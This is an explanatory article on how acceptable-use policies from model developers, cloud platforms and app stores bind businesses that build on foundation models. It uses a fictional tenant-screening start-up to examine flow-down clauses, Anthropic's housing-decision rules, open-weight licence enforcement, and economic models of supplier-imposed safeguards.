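# Acceptable-use policies in the AI supply chain: how model providers, cloud platforms and app stores restrict the businesses that build on them

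## How usage rules reach a business that builds on someone else's AI

An acceptable-use policy, which some companies call a usage policy, is the part of a supplier's contract that sets out what customers may not do with its product. Web hosts, libraries and employers had such policies long before AI companies did. The policies matter more than usual in AI because most firms that sell an AI product did not build the model inside it. They rent a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many different products can run, and must follow its owner's rules.

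The supply chain for a typical AI product has five layers. A model developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, trains the foundation model. A cloud platform or reseller runs the model on its own computers and bills for its use. A deployer is a business that puts another company's model into its own product or operations. An app store distributes the product to phones, where the end user opens it. Firms that supply models, computing or distribution are upstream, and firms that build products on them are downstream.

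For example, a fictional Chicago start-up called Lodgerank ranks rental applicants. Landlords pay a monthly fee, upload the applications for a vacant flat and get back an ordered list with a few lines of reasons beside each name. Lodgerank ranks the applicants using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It buys access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many developers. It sells the product as an iPhone app through Apple's App Store.

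The applicant has the most at stake but has no contract with any of these companies. A rule that protects her is a prosocial constraint, meaning a restriction that protects people outside the contract but places some burden on the vendor or its paying customer. Suppose a vacancy draws sixty applications, and a careful human check of the ranking takes five minutes for each. The check takes the landlord five hours and mostly benefits applicants whom the model misjudged. If Lodgerank requires the check and a rival does not, the rival has the faster product, but if the supplier of both firms requires it, neither gains by skipping it. Much of the argument about acceptable-use policies is about whether a few upstream firms can keep such rules in place when no single product vendor could sustain them alone.

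### What Lodgerank signs

A start-up of this size negotiates almost nothing. It accepts standard terms by clicking a button or simply by using the service, and ends up with nine sets of rules:

1. The Customer Agreement of AWS (2026) is the base contract for the cloud account. The account holder answers for all activity under the account and for its end users' compliance.
2. The Service Terms add rules for each AWS product. In their wording of May 2026, AWS classes other developers' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", and a customer who uses one thereby accepts the terms that go with it.
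3. The general Acceptable Use Policy covers every AWS service, with AI or without. AWS (2021) keeps it to six short prohibitions, among them illegal activity, violating the rights of others and spam.
4. The Responsible AI Policy covers AWS's AI services, third-party models included. In it AWS (2025) bans seven uses and attaches duties to "consequential decisions", with access to housing among the examples.
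5. Anthropic's commercial terms for Bedrock, in a version of August 2025, create a direct contract between Anthropic and Lodgerank. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the page that collects these agreements, names Anthropic and not AWS as the seller of Claude.
6. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the acceptable-use policy proper. The commercial terms incorporate it by reference, so it forms part of the contract although it sits on a separate web page.
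7. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* come in by the same route and deal with, among other things, sales through marketplaces such as Bedrock. So does a policy on the countries and regions that Anthropic supports.
8. Apple's developer agreement and review guidelines decide whether the app may stay in the App Store. Apple enforces them by refusing or removing the app.
9. Lodgerank's own terms of service bind the landlords. Lodgerank writes these itself.

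AWS and Anthropic can each act against Lodgerank independently. Under the Bedrock terms, Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the Usage Policy. AWS may suspend an account immediately on notice for a material breach, or if the use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. Lodgerank must also defend the case and pay the judgment if a third party sues Anthropic over a landlord's use of Claude that violates the policy. Lodgerank gives AWS a broader indemnity, which covers third-party claims about any end user's use of AWS services.

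Anthropic says its Usage Policy applies to the end users of products that integrate Claude. But a landlord who downloads Lodgerank's app has agreed only to Lodgerank's terms and Apple's, so in practice Anthropic applies the policy to her through Lodgerank.

None of the documents in this stack gives the applicant a way to enforce them. Anthropic's Bedrock terms are for the benefit of "the parties and their respective permitted successors and assigns", and she is none of these. A contract can give an outsider enforcement rights, but in Microsoft's terms for Grok that outsider is another supplier. Microsoft sells Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, on its Foundry platform. Its terms require customers there to follow xAI's acceptable-use policy and name xAI as a third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce it. If the software ranked an applicant last and nobody checked the ranking,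 she would have to rely on housing, credit-reporting or discrimination law.

### When the documents differ

Each company decides which of its own documents prevails when they conflict. At AWS, the Service Terms prevail over the Customer Agreement, which prevails over the policies. At Anthropic, the Service Specific Terms prevail over the general terms for the services they cover.

A business that uses Claude through AWS must follow both companies' rules. AWS applies its own agreement to third-party content, along with any separate terms that accompany the content. Anthropic allows marketplace customers to use Claude only in compliance with the marketplace's policies. Each contract therefore requires compliance with the other company's rules, and a breach of AWS's policy can also be a breach of Anthropic's terms.

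For most purposes, Lodgerank must therefore meet the stricter rule on each point, and that rule is not always in the same document. For a housing decision, AWS asks vaguely for "appropriate human oversight" but also requires the customer to evaluate the risks of the use and carry out testing. Anthropic's policy is far more exact about human review and adds a duty to tell the applicant, but its housing rule does not expressly require testing. One supplier is unlikely to demand what the other forbids, because nearly all of these rules are prohibitions or minimum duties, and a firm can obey two of those at once.

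The rules can also change after a business has agreed to them. Changes to Anthropic's terms take effect thirty days after it posts them. AWS's policy changes can take effect as soon as it posts them, and it leaves customers to check the website for updates.

### Flow-down clauses

A flow-down clause is a contract term that requires a customer to impose the supplier's rules on its own customers. The terms for Claude for Work, Anthropic's subscription for teams and companies, include a mild version, under which the employer must tell its users that Anthropic's Usage Policy applies to them. The Bedrock terms include another, which requires Lodgerank to warn landlords not to rely on factual assertions in Claude's output without checking them independently.

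For most of its rules, though, Anthropic uses a less direct method. The Bedrock terms allow "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the policy. Lodgerank bears the consequences if a landlord breaks the policy, which gives it a reason to copy the policy into its own terms of service, but the Bedrock terms do not require it to do so. AWS's Customer Agreement works in much the same way, but also requires a customer that learns of a violation by an end user to suspend that user's access immediately.

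Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models are also on Bedrock, goes further. Its terms on AWS's page treat any breach by a user as a breach by the customer. The customer must notify Cohere immediately and then follow its instructions, which may include cutting the user off. Cohere says in its terms that it has no access to the customer's data, apart from support requests, so it has good reason to require these reports.

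Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an intellectual-property firm's commentary on Anthropic's latest revision, warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be exposed to risk from its own users' behaviour, and suggests checking whether the company's terms of use cover this. Lodgerank's terms would need at least three clauses: the landlord will have a suitable person review the ranking, the landlord will tell applicants about the AI, and Lodgerank may close the account of a landlord who does neither.

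Anthropic wrote the rule to protect the applicant. By the time it reaches the landlord, it is a paragraph of Lodgerank's paraphrase, on a screen that she has probably accepted with one tap. The applicant's protection depends on whether the landlord acts on that paragraph.

### Prohibitions, requirements and guidelines in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic announced its current policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November, according to Marks & Clerk. The policy has three parts, and all three apply to Lodgerank's product.

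The prohibitions in Anthropic's Universal Usage Standards apply to every user and every purpose, except that Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers. Many of them, such as those on malware, weapons, election fraud and sexual material involving children, are unrelated to renting flats, but others could affect how a business screens applicants. Anthropic bans discriminatory practices based on protected attributes such as race, religion or disability. It bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which rules out a feature that scores applicants' sincerity in a video interview. It also bans scoring individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent".

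That last item matters to anyone in tenant screening. Suppose a product manager at Lodgerank proposes having Claude score each applicant's reliability from their social media posts. If the applicant doesn't know about it, the feature is forbidden, even with human review. If the applicant was notified but never agreed, the answer is less clear, because the phrase can be read as requiring either notice or consent, or both.

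Ordinary ranking falls under the High-risk Use Case Requirements, which permit a use on conditions. They cover recommendations in eleven areas, from medical diagnosis to public benefits, and a parallel set covers machines that could injure people. The housing entry includes "approving, denying, or ranking a rental or purchase application", so it clearly covers Lodgerank's core function, and two duties apply.

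The first is that a qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence if the law requires one for the activity, and remains responsible for the result. A letting agent with ten years' experience would presumably qualify, but someone who recently inherited a single flat and has never chosen a tenant might not, and a cheap screening app attracts just that sort of customer. Lodgerank could hire its own reviewers, but it would then be selling a different and more expensive service.

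The other duty is to tell the person the decision is about, in clear terms, that AI produced the recommendation behind it. Lodgerank does not have to name Claude or Anthropic.

Both duties are conduct requirements, meaning rules about what the deployer does around the model. They differ in kind from a ban on, say, writing malware, which a developer can partly build into the model by training it to refuse. Nothing in a rental application shows Claude whether a competent person will look at the ranking afterwards, or whether anyone will tell the applicant. (What suppliers can detect by other means is a large subject of its own.)

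A deployer might try to fit its product within the exceptions. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. Accepting a tenant is not on that list, so the app may not automatically approve the top candidate. The omission makes sense because accepting one applicant for a flat means turning down the others.

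A broader exclusion covers cases in which the software applies a fixed rule or formula and "the model exercises no judgment about the individual". Lodgerank could have Claude only extract income figures from payslips, then use a formula to reject everyone who earns less than three times the rent. The requirements would probably no longer apply, but applicants would not necessarily be better off, because a crude income cut-off can exclude a reliable tenant whom a model or a person would have accepted. Local housing law applies in every case, because Anthropic's requirements do not replace it.

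The Additional Use Case Guidelines apply to particular kinds of product, whether or not the use is high-risk. If Lodgerank adds a chat assistant that answers applicants' questions about the flat, it must tell them they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. If Lodgerank builds an agent (software that takes actions by itself, such as emailing referees), it is responsible for whatever the agent does through the tools available to it. Further guidelines cover products that serve minors and software in Anthropic's directories.

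### The same points at other suppliers

Lodgerank could replace Claude with another model, so it matters how many of these rules are specific to Anthropic. The most thorough comparison, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), examined 30 developers' policies line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and recorded which uses each one explicitly prohibited. It found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had the most, with 69. OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each, Meta had 44, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had only 6.

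All 30 policies prohibited breaking the law, but they varied more on other uses. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, child harm in 21, and weapons and surveillance in 7 each. Klyman measured the overlap between two developers as the share of 127 categories on which they matched, counting a match when both banned a use or neither mentioned it. Anthropic matched each of the other developers he lists as supplying models to AWS on fewer than 60% of the categories. He points out that AWS would then have to enforce several substantially different policies on one platform.

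The count measures how explicit a policy is more than how strict it is. A developer that covers harm in one broad sentence scores lower than one that lists each banned use, even if both would ban the same customer. A use missing from the list may still be banned, because the policies also have catch-all bans on illegal use.

The table compares the policies on three points they have in common. It gives the current wording for Anthropic and AWS. The entries for OpenAI, Google and Meta are from Klyman and date from April 2024, and those companies may have reworded their rules since.

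| Supplier | Weapons | Surveillance | Decisions about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bans designing, making or testing weapons, and software for targeting or fire control | Bans tracking a person without consent, from live or stored data | Qualified review and disclosure in eleven areas; outright ban in criminal justice |
| AWS, January 2025 | Bans a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control | Bans unlawful tracking, monitoring and identification | Risk evaluation, human oversight and testing; no duty to tell the individual |
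| OpenAI, in Klyman | Explicit ban | Bans certain types | Restricts legal and financial advice |
| Google, in Klyman | No explicit ban recorded | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Restricts legal and financial advice |
| Meta's Llama 2 licence, in Klyman | Explicit ban | No explicit ban recorded | Restricts legal and financial advice |

The current AWS and Anthropic policies apply different tests to surveillance and weapons. AWS prohibits tracking people if it is unlawful, while Anthropic prohibits it without consent, so a police force with full legal authority to follow a suspect's movements could comply with AWS's policy and still break Anthropic's. On weapons, AWS prohibits leaving humans out of the decision to fire, while Anthropic prohibits work on the weapon even if a human makes that decision. An arms maker that keeps an officer in the firing decision therefore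 satisfies AWS's policy on that point, but it may not use Claude for the targeting software unless Anthropic has agreed to that use in one of its government contracts.

The last column is the one that matters for Lodgerank. If it ran on one of Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's terms would no longer apply, but AWS's policy would. Lodgerank would still need human oversight but would no longer have a contractual duty to tell applicants about the AI. So, apart from any legal requirement, whether a prospective tenant learns that software ranked her may depend on which model her landlord's app uses, which neither she nor the landlord is likely to know.

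### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Everything so far assumes a hosted service. Claude runs on computers that AWS controls, and Lodgerank's app sends each application there for an answer. The supplier can therefore enforce its rules without going to court, by slowing the account down, blocking certain outputs or cutting off access. If Lodgerank thinks a suspension is unjust, it has to complain, and under Anthropic's terms a dispute that talks cannot settle goes to an arbitrator in San Francisco.

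The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's servers. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. The usage rules come in a licence that accompanies the download, and they can be as detailed as any hosted provider's. In Klyman's survey, open developers that had a policy averaged 24.5 prohibitions, against 20 for closed developers. Klyman offers one possible explanation, that long lists may be less of a burden for open developers because they often cannot enforce them against individual users.

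If Lodgerank ran Llama on a machine in its own office and ignored the licence, Meta would have to discover the breach without seeing any traffic, then bring a legal claim. That claim would be open to challenge because these licences rest on copyright, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's parameters at all. He also reports an argument about Responsible AI Licences, a family of standard licences that restrict use. According to this argument, if someone who receives a model under such a licence passes it on, they have no duty to enforce the restrictions against the new recipient, and the original developer cannot sue that recipient either.

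Klyman still expects private companies to comply with the licence in most cases, because breaking it carries legal risk, which corporate lawyers dislike. Lodgerank's investors would probably ask about compliance before investing. Meta's licence also obliges users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use, which gives a careful firm another reason to comply. The licence is least effective against people who have no lawyers or investors and intend to avoid being identified.

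Many businesses use open-weight models without ever downloading them, because a cloud platform runs the model for them. The cloud company, rather than the model's developer, can then cut off their access. Bedrock, for example, offers Qwen, a series of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with AWS itself as the seller. The additional terms for Qwen on AWS's page are mostly links to the licence files that Alibaba has published with the models. AWS's Responsible AI Policy would still require human oversight and testing for a version of Lodgerank built on Qwen. AWS could suspend it for a breach, while Alibaba could rely only on its licence.

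## The case that upstream firms can sustain restraint

If Lodgerank alone required human review, it would lose landlords to faster rivals, and those landlords' applicants would be no better protected than before. The case for upstream restraint is that Lodgerank and its rivals buy from the same few companies, so a supplier they share can require human review from all of them at once.

### Ten vendors with one supplier

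Suppose ten vendors sell tenant-screening apps, and each makes a profit of 10 a year. A safeguard costs each vendor that adopts it 1. A vendor that adopts it alone also loses another 3 in profit as customers switch to the other nine, so it earns 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. If the supplier of all ten imposes the safeguard, no vendor loses customers to another, and each earns 9.

The safeguard therefore costs a vendor 4 if it acts alone and 1 under a common rule. A founder who would give up 1 to protect applicants, but not 4, will never adopt the safeguard alone but can accept it as a common rule.

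As in a prisoner's dilemma, each vendor does better by not cooperating. But the players in a prisoner's dilemma would all gain if everyone cooperated, whereas the vendors earn 9 with the rule and 10 without it. If they care only about profit, all ten would vote against it. The gain goes to the applicants, who have no vote. A pledge among the vendors would also be fragile, because any of them could quietly drop the safeguard, save 1 and take customers from the rest. The rule has to come from a firm that has its own reason to want it and can cut off a vendor that ignores it.

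The figures also depend on landlords having no alternative to the ten apps. If the safeguard made all ten slower than a spreadsheet, some landlords would switch to spreadsheets, and each vendor would earn less than 9.

### What the supplier can afford to lose

In the same invented market, the supplier makes a profit of 2 from each of its ten vendors, or 20 in all. The rule prevents 3 a year in harm to the supplier, such as lawsuits and bad press, and costs 1 to run, for a net gain of 2. The supplier therefore breaks even if the rule drives away one vendor, or 10% of its business, and is worse off than without the rule if two leave.

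More generally, let B be the harm the supplier avoids, C the cost of running the rule, R its profit from the vendors the rule covers, and s the share of that profit it loses when vendors leave. The rule pays if

B − C > s × R, or s < (B − C) / R.

With the figures above, the limit is (3 − 1) / 20, or 10%. If the avoided harm were 6 instead of 3, the limit would rise to 25%. If it were less than 1, the rule would leave the supplier worse off even if every vendor stayed. R is profit, not revenue, so a supplier that spends most of a vendor's fee on computing loses little when that vendor leaves.

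The condition covers only whether the supplier has a reason to keep the rule. When a vendor leaves the supplier, the vendor's applicants lose the rule's protection, even if the supplier still has reason to keep it.

s is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on the vendors' own calculations. A vendor that moves to a supplier without the rule saves the 1 it was spending on the safeguard, and may also win custom from the nine that stay. If it wins 3, as much as a lone restrained vendor loses, it gains 4 by leaving. It will then stay only if moving costs more than 4 or the other suppliers have the same rule. The pressure that makes a common rule necessary therefore also gives each vendor a reason to escape it, and the sceptics' case rests largely on this point. Those who trust upstream rules reply that escape is expensive. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair,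 Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that a handful of firms dominate the most advanced models and that moving an application from one model to another can be costly.

### Why the supplier might gain more than a vendor

For the argument to hold, B must also be large and C must be small. Supporters can point to three advantages a supplier has over any one vendor.

A supplier can build a safeguard once for everyone. If ten vendors each train their apps not to guess an applicant's religion from her name, they repeat work that Anthropic could do once by training Claude. But this applies only to safeguards in the model or in the filters around it. Nobody can do the landlord's five hours of checking centrally. For conduct requirements like this, the supplier's only advantage is that it can impose the same burden on everyone.

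An upstream supplier can also compare activity across customers. A fraudster who writes fake rental listings through ten different apps might send each one a few odd requests that look harmless on their own. The supplier of all ten apps might notice that the requests match, provided that it has adequate logs and its contracts allow it to examine them.

Finally, the supplier has more to lose. Lodgerank could close after a scandal and reopen under another name, but Anthropic could hardly do the same. The argument from legal liability is weaker than it first appears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the economic analysis of accident law, under which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, any party that isn't liable will tend to invest too little in doing so. By that standard a model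 supplier should carry some of the risk. But the same work finds that product-liability rules are hard to apply to model providers, and that contracts divide the loss between provider and deployer without assigning any of it to the person harmed.

Anthropic's Bedrock terms shift the risk further down the supply chain by requiring Lodgerank to cover claims that arise from a landlord's breach of the policy. A small start-up can pay only so much, so some of the exposure stays with Anthropic. For now, though, B probably consists more of reputation than of court judgments. That favours rules against harms that make the news, which seldom include an applicant being wrongly ranked fortieth.

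### Gatekeepers

Legal scholars developed a version of this argument long before foundation models existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people responsible for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but could have prevented. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used "gatekeeper liability" to mean liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant can stop a fraud that requires their signature by refusing to sign the accounts, without having to catch the fraudster or prove anything in court.

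A hosted model gives its supplier the same kind of power. Lodgerank cannot rank anyone if Anthropic or AWS stops answering its requests. The analogy is weaker on motive, because Kraakman's gatekeepers act to avoid legal punishment, while an AI supplier that writes an acceptable-use policy has mostly chosen to do so. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms whose methods look more like Anthropic's. They reserve a contractual right to inspect the businesses they deal with, and they pressure or punish those that break the rules, but they too act on a public mandate. Gatekeeper theory therefore explains a supplier's ability to enforce a rule much better than its willingness to keep enforcing one that costs it money.

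*Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* offers some support for voluntary gatekeeping. The article is about certifiers, intermediaries who vouch for a producer's quality to its buyers, and it argues that in many situations contracts alone should give them enough incentive to screen accurately, although markets may fail. This works only if buyers want the certificate. A landlord may well pay more for an app that reads payslips correctly, so a supplier known for accuracy could profit. The landlord has less reason to pay for a check that mainly benefits the applicants he turns down.

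In AI policy, the closest idea to Kraakman's is control over access to hosted models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, lists seven enforcement mechanisms and puts access control first. Under access control, the platform serves only identified customers on documented terms and can revoke their access. The survey credits Heim and colleagues with treating this as a foundation for other enforcement. Its examples show that platforms already have such controls. AWS controls access by account and by role, and Google requires explicit consent before customers can use certain advanced models, including Claude models. OpenAI sorts customers into six tiers, but the thresholds between them run from $5 to $1,000 paid, so a customer's tier shows how much it has spent but little about how it behaves.

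A related argument covers models that anyone can download, where the supplier cannot cut off access. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that licences are hard to enforce in court but holds that usage policies can still shape behaviour. It proposes that users acknowledge the safety terms before downloading, that the community report violations, and that hosting sites be allowed to remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. The last measure restores a gatekeeper, since the hosting site can withhold its cooperation even if the developer cannot.

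Others are more worried than hopeful about this upstream power. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that firms that control scarce resources at the top of the chain can set prices and indirectly control the risks further down. The case for upstream restraint depends on that control, though firms may also use it for other purposes.

### Models of a supplier and the firms that build on it

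Economists and computer scientists have modelled the relationship between supplier and vendor as a formal game. The earliest such paper, *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), describes a "generalist" who builds a general-purpose technology and a "specialist" who adapts it to one field. They first agree how to split the revenue, then the generalist invests, and then the specialist decides how much to add. In the paper's example, the generalist brings performance to 21, the specialist raises it to 25, and they split revenue of 25 into 20 and 5.

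In the game, the specialist usually keeps a share of the revenue, even if the generalist could do the work far more cheaply, because the specialist can refuse the deal. Specialists fall into three groups: contributors, who improve the product; free-riders, who sell it unchanged; and abstainers, who stay out. The game covers only performance and assumes that both sides know each other's costs and that nobody outside the contract can be harmed.

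Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added safety and a regulator who can set a minimum safety level for either player. In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety level of the finished product. Each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further step costs more than the last. The first three rows below use the minimums from their worked examples, with the revenue split equally throughout.

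| Rule | Safety level the supplier reaches | Safety of the finished product | Supplier's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Vendor must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Supplier must reach 0.5, vendor 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Supplier chooses the vendor's minimum | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.42 | 0 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect. Once the vendor has to reach 0.49, the supplier can stop investing and leave all the work to the vendor. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule at all, and the vendor loses almost all its profit. In the third row, minimums on both players double the product's safety and raise both players' profits. They could not have reached that result through an informal agreement, because the vendor moves last and saves money by stopping early. Laufer and colleagues call this a prisoner's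 dilemma dynamic and describe regulation as a "commitment device", since it holds each side to a promise it would otherwise break.

An acceptable-use policy could serve as a private commitment device, because the supplier can suspend a vendor that stops early. The fourth row applies the same formulas to a supplier that sets the vendor's minimum safety level to maximise its own earnings. The supplier picks 1.125, more than twice the safety of the unregulated product. This result is about as favourable as possible to the case for upstream restraint, since a supplier that cares only about money chooses a strict rule.

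That result depends heavily on the assumptions. The game leaves the vendor with no profit, but in practice the vendor would demand a larger share or look for another supplier. The second row also shows a risk of rules that bind only the vendor, such as Anthropic's review requirement. The supplier gains by shifting the effort onto the vendor. Safety also brings in revenue in this game. If buyers paid nothing for it, neither player would invest, and the supplier would have no reason to ask for more.

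*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalizes the "build it once" argument and includes competition between vendors. In the model, one provider supplies several firms that sell similar products. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms then add safety work of their own and compete for customers. The provider's work makes every firm's product safer, while a firm's work helps only itself, so the return on the provider's spending grows with the number of firms. With enough firms, the provider may do so much safety work that the firms do none. If the provider does a little more, the firms cut back, but total safety never falls.

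But the provider may still spend less than would maximize the industry's profits, because it receives only part of the value it creates, through higher fees. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they cannot arrange this when each bargains with it separately over fees.

Tsoy's other main result goes against the premise of the ten-vendor example. Competition generally makes firms spend *more* on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Both can hold because Tsoy assumes that firms bear the losses from their accidents, through fines or lost reputation, and gives the example of a travel agency's chatbot that hands out bad legal advice. A customer who gets bad advice will complain, but an applicant whom the software misjudged will probably never find out, so Lodgerank has no commercial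 reason to prevent the mistake. Vendors may not need a supplier's rule to make them avoid accidents that hurt their own business. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the reason for some of the strictest prohibitions in suppliers' policies.

The bargaining in this model would lower the 10% limit. Tsoy's provider earns a fixed share of each firm's gain from using the model, so anything that makes the model less profitable to a firm also lowers the fee. In the invented market, a vendor and the supplier together earn 12 from each app, of which the supplier takes 2, or a sixth. If all of that depends on the model, the supplier's share falls to about 1.83 when the safeguard reduces the total to 11. Over ten vendors the supplier loses 1.67, which reduces its net gain from 2 to 0.33. That is less than 2% of its profit from the vendors, so losing a single vendor would make the rule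 unprofitable.

How much this matters depends on who can bargain. Lodgerank accepts a standard price and gets no discount for the trouble the policy causes it. But Hopkins and colleagues note that large business customers can have considerable influence over model and infrastructure providers. A supplier with thousands of small customers can therefore keep a costly rule more easily than one that depends on a few big accounts.

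A provider may also well favour a measure that the vendors building on its model would resist. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models one provider and two competing vendors, and finds that policies promoting competition on quality raise the provider's profit and lower the vendors'. However, the gains it studies go to consumers, and in tenant screening the consumer is the landlord rather than the applicant.

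Both safety models have a single supplier in their main analysis, so s is zero unless a vendor gives up AI altogether. Xu and colleagues (2025) relaxed this assumption in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a study of how openly developers share their models. In their game, an established developer sets its terms in the first period, knowing that a competitor will arrive in the second and that the deployer may then switch. Lodgerank could switch now, since Bedrock already offers Cohere's models and Qwen alongside Claude.

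## The case that competition will weaken the rules

A shared supplier can make human review affordable for Lodgerank only if the supplier can require it without losing too much business. Sceptics doubt that it can, because model suppliers also face competition.

### Suppliers have competitors

If Anthropic requires human review of tenant rankings and another supplier does not, Anthropic must decide, as Lodgerank did, whether to keep a costly safeguard that a rival does without. But no firm above the model developers could bind them all. AWS comes closest because it applies one Responsible AI Policy to many developers' models, though it competes with other clouds.

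Klyman suggests that a developer that wants as many business customers as possible may do without a usage policy, because a client's cautious lawyers could recommend a model that has none. The models he lists without a policy include Grok-1 from xAI and Mixtral-8x7B from the French developer Mistral, though Mistral did have a policy for its hosted service.

Developers have also loosened existing rules. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier. That July, Meta began to let customers train other models on Llama's outputs, which Klyman suggests may have been an attempt to gain market share. Only the OpenAI change fits the sceptics' case well, because Meta's old rule mainly protected Meta from competitors. Competition may have removed a restriction that did little for anyone else.

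The best reply is that a supplier can gain from a rule even if its rivals have none. If fraudsters use Claude, Anthropic gets the bad press whatever OpenAI permits. Klyman concludes that developers adopt these policies to reduce their own legal and reputational risks. Because more of the policies ban misinformation than child sexual abuse material, he suspects that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. Competitors can also coordinate without a binding agreement. In 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs jointly recommended that developers publish usage guidelines that prohibit material harm.

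So competition should weaken some rules much faster than others. A ban on election fraud drives away few honest customers, while requiring human review slows down every tenant-screening vendor, so a supplier would be tempted to drop the review requirement first.

### Exemptions for large customers

A supplier can keep both its policy and its biggest customers by exempting those customers from some of the rules. Klyman notes that corporate customers may be able to negotiate more permissive terms, while individual users cannot. He gives the example of weapons manufacturers, which could obtain a custom contract even if the standard policy excludes them. Such contracts are usually private, so readers of the public policy cannot tell which customers it binds. A government may go further and demand an "all lawful uses" term, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. This term lets the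 government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's policy prohibits it.

How much an exemption hurts Lodgerank depends on who gets it. Suppose a property company with 50,000 flats negotiates an exemption from the review requirement. If it screens tenants only for its own buildings, Lodgerank loses no business, although a great many applicants lose their protection. If it also sells its screening software to other landlords, Lodgerank has a competitor that may skip the review, and the rule no longer holds competitors to the same requirement.

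However, a supplier can still control a customer that it exempts from its standard policy. It can ask a large customer for things that would be impractical across thousands of small accounts, such as an annual audit or a named person who answers for each decision. It also knows who the customer is, and a large company has more to lose in court than a start-up does. A strict standard policy for small customers and a negotiated one for large customers could therefore protect the public about equally well. Whether they do depends on the terms of the private contracts, which the public cannot check.

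### Leaving for an open-weight model

Rules also affect which customers stay with a supplier. Suppose one vendor sells screening software to housing charities whose staff read every application anyway, and another promises landlords a decision in ten seconds. A rule requiring human review barely affects the first vendor but destroys the second one's main selling point. The second vendor therefore has far more reason to leave, and the applicants it screens are the ones who most need the rule. Once it leaves, the supplier's remaining customers look more compliant, so a low violation rate can mean either that the rule works or that the worst offenders have gone elsewhere.

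Open-weight models make this easier, because the vendor can run the model itself instead of finding a lenient supplier. Vendors have many models to choose from. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a count by Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. That count does not measure how many businesses switched to open-weight models to escape a rule.

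The best reply is that leaving for an open-weight model is difficult. The vendor needs computers and people who can run the model, and if it rents the computers from a cloud platform, that platform's policy applies instead. The model's licence may also contain a usage policy. However, there are several reasons to think many of these licences are unenforceable, which weakens the reply.

### Whether the licence follows the model

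Most popular open-weight models have no usage policy to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that, in January 2026, only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face carried one. Permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and redistribute a model with few conditions, covered 61.4%. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the study did not count it because neither the licences nor the models' documentation pages mention it.

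A policy like that may have no legal force. Most of the Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use and redistribute them and does not require the user to accept anything. A web page that then forbids certain uses contradicts permission the user already has. American courts are also reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had notice of them.

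Putting the restrictions in the licence solves that problem but leaves the harder one of enforcing them further down the chain. Suppose a developer releases a model under a licence that bans discriminatory uses. A consultancy adapts the model to read rental applications and posts its own version, which Lodgerank downloads and uses to discriminate. The developer has dealt only with the consultancy, so it may not be able to stop Lodgerank.

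In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Henderson and Lemley explain why enforcing the terms against Lodgerank might fail. Intellectual-property rights hold against everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer with copyright in the model could therefore pursue Lodgerank without having a contract with it. But Henderson and Lemley think a model's parameters probably can't be copyrighted, since courts may see them as purely functional. The developer would then have only its contract with the consultancy to rely on.

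Klyman reports the lawyer Kate Downing's objection to Responsible AI Licences, which she thinks holds even if copyright causes no difficulty. On her reading, only the consultancy could act against Lodgerank. The consultancy has no obligation to do so, and would be suing its own customer or user if it did.

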